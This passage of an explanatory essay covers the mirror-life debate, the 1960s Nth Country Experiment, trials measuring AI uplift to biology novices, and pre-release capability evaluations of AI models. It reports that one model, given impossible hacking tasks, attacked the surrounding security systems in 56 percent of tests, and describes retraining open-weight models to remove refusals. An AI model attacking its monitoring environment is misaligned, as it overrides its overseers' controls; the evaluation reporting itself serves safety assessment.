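which is eight times the chance of a large asteroid impact this century on Sagan and Ostro's figures. The claims are not really independent, because a mismatch of shapes lies behind the failures of immune systems, natural enemies and antibiotics alike. If it defeats one of them, it is more likely to defeat the others, so the combined chance would be higher than simple multiplication suggests.

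Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody has shown the harm would be low enough to justify making a mirror bacterium, and that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to make one. They have not established a minimum level of harm either, since no mirror bacterium exists. Their position is reasonable if the benefits are small, which they think is the case because chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria.

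### Accident and misuse

A laboratory could do a lot to prevent an accident by working behind several physical barriers and designing the bacterium to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature. But Adamala and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, equipment fails even in the most secure laboratories, and bacteria can evolve to survive without the nutrient. Building in several such dependences would make escape less likely but not impossible.

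These precautions would not protect against deliberate misuse, because people could remove a safeguard built into an organism. Adamala and colleagues think this would be comparatively easy once somebody had made the first cell, and that others could copy the method and leave the safeguards out. They therefore oppose making even a mirror bacterium that could not survive outside a laboratory.

It is hard to say who would want to misuse a mirror bacterium. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some people might reject the scientific warnings, believe they could control the organism, or expect it to work as a controllable weapon. A government that believed the warnings would have little use for a weapon that could kill its own population and crops. That risk would not deter someone who wanted mass death, but such a person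 could not make a mirror bacterium today and would probably depend on well-funded scientists to do the hard part first. So if legitimate researchers hold back from that work, they also make misuse less likely.

### Doubts about the warning

Some scientists doubt that a mirror cell would do well. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, as saying that nobody knows whether such organisms would be "viable, competitive, or stable" outside carefully controlled conditions. The article also quotes a dismissal of the threat on the grounds that "no one's ever come close to making mirror life". That is a reason to think mirror life is a long way off, but it has no bearing on what a mirror bacterium could do if somebody made one.

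The best-known critic, Zhu (2025), is a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror molecules himself. He says a mirror cell is still far off. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone had reported. Since 2016 the group has been trying to make a highly simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, and it is still years from succeeding. A cell contains hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, and scientists have not yet identified all of them.

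Zhu argues that nobody can properly judge the risks and benefits this far in advance, and that it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before anyone electrified a city. But an electrical accident injures the people nearby and engineers learn from it, whereas the first accident with a mirror bacterium might be irreversible. Zhu's better objection is that, by the same reasoning, governments would need precautionary rules for many distant dangers in other sciences. The scientists have to answer that few other dangers combine such severe harm with such small benefits, and people could reasonably disagree about how many do.

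Zhu also fears that restrictions would hinder useful work. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs, and others might store data, detect disease or break down plastic. Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, told Nature that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. Adamala and colleagues explicitly recommend no new restrictions on making mirror proteins or DNA for research and medicine, and want most work on synthetic cells to continue. Zhu has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment to prevent the creation of dangerous molecules or organisms of either handedness. The two sides are therefore closer than the word "ban" implies, but they disagree about the steps between a useful molecule and a living cell.

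### Where to stop

The early steps towards making a mirror bacterium are useful in themselves, but the later ones mostly are not. Limiting research to the first few steps would mean giving up valuable work to prevent something that may never happen, while a limit near the end would allow that work but leave a reckless or malicious group with little left to do to make the bacterium.

*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, by John Evans and four co-authors in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that a rule against work that could someday help build mirror bacteria might stifle biochemistry in general, because "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge". Evans and his co-authors, two of whom had signed the *Science* warning, prefer a clear line that scientists can apply to their own work, like the one in human gene editing between changes that affect only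 the patient and changes that children inherit.

People disagree most about whether to draw such a line at the mirror ribosome. Zhu expects it to greatly speed up drug discovery, because it could make many mirror proteins quickly. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that creating one might be a red line, while other participants asked how much work would remain between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. If that work would take decades, banning the ribosome would give up a lot of medicine for little safety. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if researchers never put one into a cell.

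Adamala and colleagues would draw a line further along, at a complete set of mirror genes or of the proteins a cell needs. Lilienthal's board made a similar choice in 1946, when it looked for activities that would be suspicious whatever the owner said. Drug companies need individual mirror proteins, but it is hard to see why they would need every protein in a bacterium. This line would be harder to enforce than the board's, because uranium mines are large and rare, while the equipment for making mirror bacteria is common in biology laboratories.

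Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead of a ban, to take effect when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He thinks a mirror cell would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to write rules. Adamala and colleagues expect that the same method could work with mirror parts once chemists can make them all. Whether Zhu's checkpoint is early enough therefore depends on how long chemists would need to make those parts, which neither side can calculate.

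In the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, the organisers of another workshop recommend "evidence gates", milestones fixed in advance at which people would reassess the risk. All such schemes are weak in that they guide only people who want guidance. A reply to Evans's article, Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objects that the article pays too little attention to people who would build mirror organisms to do harm.

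### The gene-drive warning of 2014

Kevin Esvelt and George Church, who both signed the 2024 warning, had helped write a similar one ten years earlier. In July 2014 they and their colleagues described how the gene-editing tool CRISPR could make gene drives practical. A parent normally passes a particular version of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and releasing a few animals could change a whole wild population. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it might also alter a species in countries that never agreed to its use. They called for public discussion, safeguards and better regulation before anyone released a gene drive.

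Only a few months after the warning, in March 2015, two biologists in California reported a working CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies. Later that year they joined Esvelt, Church and others in recommending safeguards for laboratory work. Ten years after the warning, nobody had released a gene drive into the wild. It is impossible to say how much the warning contributed, because the technology was also difficult and regulators were cautious.

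Esvelt and Church asked for different things in 2014 and 2024, and the differences between gene drives and mirror bacteria justify this. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so banning gene drives could lead to many deaths, while Adamala and colleagues can name no comparable benefit from mirror bacteria. Gene drives also spread only when animals mate, and researchers can design them to stop or to be reversible. At the National Academies workshop, the legal scholar Alta Charo compared such controls, which the US military research programme Safe Genes develops, to nets around a trampoline that let people jump higher. Nobody has proposed a comparable control for mirror bacteria that a malicious user could not remove.

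Charo also described how US intelligence officials listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction in their 2016 annual threat assessment, later downgraded it to a technology to watch, and eventually dropped it. At a 2015 summit on human gene editing, the organisers called for a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", which they did not define. Charo considers a moratorium with no criteria for ending it a disguised prohibition. The *Science* paper does give a condition, compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but it does not specify which experimental results would be enough.

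### From Asilomar to RAND

The Congressional Research Service briefed Congress in January 2025, the month after the warning. It noted that a moratorium would give people time to discuss the risks, but could also slow useful research and drive scientists abroad if other countries did not join. In February 2025, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed. Several US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life.

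UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further in a July 2025 draft report, recommending a precautionary global moratorium. The committee can only advise, and Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce one. By February 2026, according to Ireland, there was still no sign of a moratorium. Some of the people behind the 2024 warning argue in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is "not enough" and that governments need lasting policy.

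The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the *Science* authors advise, requested and paid for the National Academies workshop held in September 2025. The proceedings record the opinions of individual speakers and contain no joint conclusion. Speakers generally saw great promise in mirror molecules but differed widely on how dangerous a living mirror cell would be. Several wanted experiments to settle part of the disagreement, for example by exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror components that cannot multiply. Such experiments could test the claim about immunity without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror cell.

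In July 2026 RAND published a strategy for the US government. Kalra and colleagues reject the usual approach of watching a technology develop and adjusting the rules, because they see few reliable early warning signs and because containment might become impossible after the first successful experiment. They recommend that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and share its risk assessments openly. They also recommend that it promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so.

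That last recommendation is easier to accept for mirror bacteria than for most weapons. A country that disarms alone may be left vulnerable to a rival, but having its own mirror bacterium would not defend it against somebody else's. Kalra and colleagues also consider secrecy unworkable and destabilising, and warn that cooperating only with allies could set off the competition they want to prevent. They take the scientists' assessment of the danger as sufficient reason to plan, so their strategy is not independent evidence of that danger.

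### A test for mirror cells

A ban would be easier to check if inspectors could recognise a mirror cell. At a British government meeting in January 2025, experts noted that current biological surveillance methods would miss one because they detect only natural handedness. In October 2026, MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) proposed a way to detect mirror cells in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Nield (2026) brought the proposal to a wider audience in November with *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

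Their method uses fluorescent dyes that attach to DNA and other parts of a cell. When a dye attaches to a twisted molecule, the light it gives off can twist too, and a detector measures the balance with

g = 2(L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the intensities of left- and right-twisting light. The value runs from −2 to +2, and mirror DNA should give the opposite sign to natural DNA.

A single dye could give a misleading result, since natural DNA sometimes twists to the left, and the archaea, a large group of microbes, have membrane molecules of the opposite handedness to those of bacteria. MacKenzie and colleagues therefore want a panel of dyes that must all give the same result. They have not yet shown that the panel works. They suggest testing the principle on natural left-twisting DNA, which can be done without making mirror DNA.

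Some laboratories already have microscopes that can read such signals from a single cell. These would be useful for examining a swab from a suspect laboratory, but much less useful for finding the first few mirror bacteria in a field or a river, because nobody would know which samples to examine.

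## The Nth Country Experiment and trials of AI assistance

Once scientists have shown how to make a dangerous organism, whether a malicious group could copy it depends partly on the group's skill. To find out how far people without special training could get with the tools around them, an assessor has to have some of them try, because no calculation can establish what they can learn, whether they will notice their mistakes and when they will give up.

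The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, did this for nuclear weapons between 1964 and 1967. Since 2024, AI companies and research groups have run trials to see whether AI models help non-experts with sensitive biology.

### Three physicists at Livermore

US analysts had been asking which country would become the fourth nuclear power. After France did so in 1960, they began to discuss an "Nth country" instead, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The likelihood of this depended partly on whether a country could design a bomb without access to secrets.

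The main record of the experiment is *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). The laboratory began the experiment in May 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a physics doctorate, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. All three were in their late twenties and none had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics. Selden said he had known nothing about explosives except that TNT was the name of one.

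They had to design a bomb, a few of which would give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything that was not secret, including a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors published since 1945, but had to be able to identify every source they used. They could also ask for help with computing. They still needed security clearances, because US law treats a weapon design as secret from the moment somebody writes it down.

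The laboratory's managers worried most that the three physicists would pick up hints in conversation with the experienced weapon designers who worked in the same complex. Even a raised eyebrow could have shown the physicists that they were on the right track. They therefore dealt with their supervising committee only in writing, through a single contact. When they wanted an experiment, they described it and the result they needed, and the committee, standing in for the small country's laboratories, wrote back with an answer. The report calls these experiments "hypothetical tests".

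The arrangement slowed them down. They spent a lot of time wording requests, and early on they held some back for fear of looking foolish. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took almost three, though much of it was part-time and the total came to about three person-years. The physicists had a complete design by December 1965 but kept improving it, always expecting to finish in a month or two.

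Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the work with computer programs that the three designers had not been allowed to use. They disagreed with some of the predictions and thought the designers were too confident about the size of the explosion. They also suspected that the designers had chosen a harder problem than necessary because it appealed to them as scientists, whereas a real government might have wanted quick results. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the bomb on paper.

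Government censors have blacked out Frank's conclusions, but the National Security Archive has found the outcome in other documents. Frank told officials it was not secret that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. A State Department notice described the result as a workable design. Dobson later recalled hearing that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

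### What the experiment left out

The experiment established a lower bound: three good physicists with a library, some computing help and three person-years could design a fission bomb.

The bound covers only design, because one of the operating rules required the physicists to assume that anyone could make any material into any shape. This removed procurement and manufacture, the expensive parts, from the exercise. According to an appendix to the report, the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred.

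The experiment also did not test whether a country could keep a weapons programme secret. The three physicists worked in a guarded laboratory with their employer's approval, while a real programme might have had to hide a reactor from foreign intelligence services. The experiment could not show whether a country would choose to build a bomb either, because the physicists designed one at their laboratory's request. The result was therefore of little use for checking Kennedy's forecast, which was too high largely because many countries that could have built a bomb decided not to.

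When asked at a later briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank thought not, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also thought that people overrated what a country could learn from a few sheets of stolen paper, because understanding is much harder to pass on than facts. Such papers lack what scholars call tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and from colleagues and find hard to write down. The experiment tested some of this, since the physicists had to develop their own judgment without advice, but it did not test the skills of machinists or chemists because nobody had to build anything.

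### Planning with and without an AI model

The Livermore experiment had no control group and didn't need one, because it tested only whether the three physicists could design a nuclear weapon. People who assess AI models usually want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. They therefore need a second group that works without the model, normally with only the internet.

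RAND and OpenAI published the first well-known trials in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without an AI model. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists who used its GPT-4 model scored 0.88 points higher than those who did not, and students who used it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models used in both trials are now several generations old.

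In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of its Claude model without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. With so few people in each group, chance could have had a large effect on the result. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

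Graders can judge whether such a plan looks right, but nobody tries to carry it out. The Livermore experiment left out the same step. The obvious remedy is to have novices attempt a harmless task in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory tried this first on a small scale. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a trial in which ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to insert a harmless piece of DNA into common laboratory bacteria and get them to produce a protein fragment. Some had an AI reasoning model and the rest had only the internet. The results tended to favour the AI group but were not statistically significant, and significance would have been unlikely with only ten people. For example, if four out of five people succeeded with the model and one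 out of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in ten.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest trial so far. Researchers at the organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everybody had first taken a four-hour course in using such models.

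The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

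The AI group did better on other measures. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight because it was chosen after the results were in, but its estimate is consistent with the results for the intermediate steps.

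The trial left out some of the same things as the Nth Country Experiment. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project.

### A doubling that the trial would probably have missed

"No significant difference" can mean that there is no effect or that the trial was too small to see one. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If two groups of n people have true success rates p₁ and p₂, the gap between them, in units of the variation that chance produces, should be about

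z = (p₂ − p₁) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The observed z will vary around this value, typically by about 1 in either direction. In the test Hong and colleagues used, a result is significant if z is above roughly 1.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with AI. With 75 people in each group, those rates give an expected z of 3.0, well above the significance threshold, and a power of about 90 percent.

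But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6 percent of the internet group finished. Suppose AI doubled this to 13.2 percent. With 76 people in each group, the expected z is only 1.4, so the observed z would reach the significance threshold about 39 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues calculated a power of 36 percent for a slightly smaller effect. A 90 percent chance of detecting the doubling would have required about 350 people in each group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

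The confidence interval includes both a large reduction in success and a doubling, but it makes a fivefold improvement in the main measure unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore expresses some confidence that the models of the time had no large effect. That is reasonable for these tasks and participants, but a government would be mistaken to read the result as "AI does not help".

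### Better answers on paper

A second trial from February 2026 gave a very different impression, although it used many of the same models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, typically did one longer coding task each, under one of these two conditions.

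Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent with AI. The reported 4.16-fold improvement (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

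*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. One plausible reason is that a written question already states the problem, while a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice and describe the problem before a model can help. Another is that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of what they were looking at.

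Laboratory work also consists of many steps that all have to succeed. Suppose a novice has a 30 percent chance of planning a task correctly and then a 10 percent chance of carrying it out, so 3 percent of novices succeed overall. If AI raises the first figure to 90 percent and leaves the second unchanged, 9 percent will succeed. The written test would show a large improvement, but a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group would fail to detect the tripling in overall success about half the time.

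The novices often got less out of the models than they could have. On one set of molecular biology questions, AI models working alone scored 0.49, while novices using them scored 0.25. Zhang and colleagues think that many participants trusted the models too little. A trial with people therefore measures the users' skill as well as the model's ability, and users will probably improve with practice. Testing models alone avoids this problem, but it can't show what a person could do with the answers.

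*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that poor lab technique only partly explained the weak laboratory result. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, which made technique look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

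The models often caused the mistakes by giving incorrect advice on a step that needed no manual skill. The 41 percent figure may overstate how easy the manual work was, because people who spotted the bad advice were perhaps more careful in general. Still, the gap between planning and doing was smaller than it first appeared, because much of the planning had been wrong.

### Last year's model

Developers can fix bad advice, and to some extent they have. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

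Later models tend to be at least as able as earlier ones, so a positive result usually carries over to them unless their makers block the relevant help, but a null result does not. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and OpenAI had released a new generation of its model before the last session. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), concedes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

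Developers have therefore continued to rely on written exercises, which are quicker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on writing a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the new model working as an agent. People using the new model still made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic had judged in the *System Card* (2026) for its next models that they could meaningfully help someone with basic training, and it had added biology safeguards to the version for general use.

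The choice of control group matters more as models spread. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which people worked for five hours with either Beam, which anyone can download, or another model. That comparison can show whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, but not how much help that is. Even if each trial in a series found no difference between a new model and the one before it, the total help available could still rise steadily.

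Governments have also begun to commission trials, in biology and other fields. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-person trial for the UK AI Security Institute on whether AI helps less skilled attackers break into computers.

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not give the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the Active Site trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They thought such a result would be accompanied by a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their record is a reason for some caution, since they had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. But it makes sense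 that they expected the risk to rise less than the skill, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, secrecy and a motive.

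## General-purpose AI models tested before release, 2023 to 2026

Trials with human participants can take months, so most decisions about releasing an AI model depend on tests of the model alone. Company staff, and sometimes outside institutes, give the model tasks that resemble steps in a serious attack and record how many it completes. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy linking such tests to precautions. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

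### A product without one purpose

A drone's maker can describe it as a flying camera, but the equivalent description of a general-purpose AI model, that it carries out written instructions, covers most of what people do at a computer. An assessor can learn from the intended purpose which customers the company hopes for, but not what the model could do for somebody else. Hickey points out in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that a model that answers a shop's customers could also analyse intelligence reports, and one that helps doctors with diagnosis could help army medics decide whom to treat first. Hickey worries mainly that governments will misread each other, because converting a civilian model to military use costs so little.

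Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it. The weights are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, and the model's abilities depend on them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, where they can filter requests and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. Once the weights are public, strangers can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests or train it in a new skill. An assessor of an open-weight model therefore has to consider every model that somebody could make from it.

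Even a specialised program can be easy to repurpose. In 2022 researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported reversing one goal in a program that proposes new molecules. The program normally marked down molecules it predicted would be toxic. With the goal reversed, it favoured them, and within hours it had proposed thousands, including some known poisons. The researchers did not make any of them, and turning a molecule predicted to be toxic into a usable weapon would take much more work. But they had worked in the field for years without thinking of this use.

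### From a threat to a decision

A capability evaluation usually starts with a threat scenario and ends with a decision about the model. OpenAI's assessment of its GPT-6 Astra model in August and September 2026 is a well-documented example.

Evaluators begin with a threat scenario, which sets out who might cause what harm and what stops them now. Few hackers have the skill to find an unknown flaw in well-protected software and turn it into an exploit, a working means of attack. Evaluators can't have a model attack a hospital's computers, so they choose a proxy task, a safer task that requires much the same skill. One set of proxy tasks, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model reads a description of each flaw and has to build an exploit in a closed test environment.

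Elicitation is the effort testers make to get an AI model to show the most it can do. They may give it tools, more computing time and repeated attempts, or use a version that does not refuse requests. If testers do little elicitation, a low score may understate what the model can do.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working exploits for them.

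Evaluators then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stated duties or precautions. OpenAI calls its upper threshold Critical. For hacking, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

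The last step is to decide how to respond to the results. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold. Two days later it released the model widely, but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI was right to act before it was certain, because after the preliminary tests it no longer had reason to think Astra was safe without extra precautions.

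The weakest part of such an evaluation is usually the inference from the proxy task to the real threat. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Proxy tasks can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a real attacker has to find the flaw as well as exploit it, and may face security staff who are watching. They can also make a model look weaker than it is. ExploitGym, another hacking test, contains 898 real flaws, but its designers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent can be exploited in the way the test requires. A model that scored 65 percent might therefore have solved every solvable task.

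### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Before OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers gave the model questions about creating biological threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that it scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it, it scored higher than human experts on the same questions. The zero reflected the model's tendency to refuse and gave almost no information about what it could do.

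A model's tendency to refuse is a safeguard that may fail, because an attacker chooses the instructions and can sometimes change the model to remove it. To assess deliberate misuse, evaluators therefore need to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Tendencies matter more when the concern is harm that no user asked for. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated network to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests. OpenAI reports that Astra, the more capable model, never did.

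Measuring a model's tendencies is closer to forecasting consequences than to setting a bound on what the model could be made to do, because it predicts behaviour in situations that resemble the test. Evaluators can, however, run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, which gives them an advantage over people who forecast what a society will do.

### What 300 failures can show

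An attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

An attacker who keeps trying would almost certainly succeed eventually with a model that scores 1 percent, even though that score looks like a failure in a table of results.

Evaluators have the opposite problem. Suppose a model fails a task 300 times in a row. It might be unable to do the task, or it might have a low success rate p and have been unlucky. The highest rate that would still produce 300 straight failures 5 percent of the time comes from

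(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.01. With 95 percent confidence, then, the evaluators can say only that the success rate is below about 1 percent, which is the rate that made the attacker almost certain to succeed. To show that 1,000 attempts would have no more than a 5 percent chance of producing a success, they would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time. Wallace and colleagues asked many copies of a model the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score. Repetition helps most when the attacker can easily tell success from failure, as with a software exploit, but a mistake in a biological protocol may not show up for weeks.

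Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of the hardest set of hacking puzzles in their study. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code in private, but on a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

### OpenAI retrains its own model

OpenAI could not take back the weights of gpt-oss once it published them, so Wallace and colleagues first tested how dangerous somebody else could make the model. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

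OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with one closed model and three open-weight models. The closed model was its own o3, which it had judged to be below High, the lower of its two thresholds. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High as well. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all Chinese, and they represented what an attacker could already download.

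In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, retraining hardly helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. All the models tested scored zero on the simulated networks unless they had hints.

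OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

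The study calls its result a worst case, but retraining a model gives only a lower bound, since it shows that somebody could make gpt-oss at least that capable. OpenAI treated the result as an upper bound by assuming that nobody would do much better than its own engineers. That assumption was fair in August 2025, but it weakens as training methods improve, and the weights will stay public. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools.

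The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models, so those models' scores were too low. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, which is an error on the side of caution. As in the trials with people, comparing each model only with existing ones can hide a steady rise in total risk, so Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider absolute risk too.

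### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but did not offer it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that a programme called Project Glasswing instead gave a few major technology companies access, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic backed the programme with up to $100 million of free use.

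Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of tests, and the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to disaster. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached one conclusion about the model's ability to find flaws and another about its ability to exploit them.

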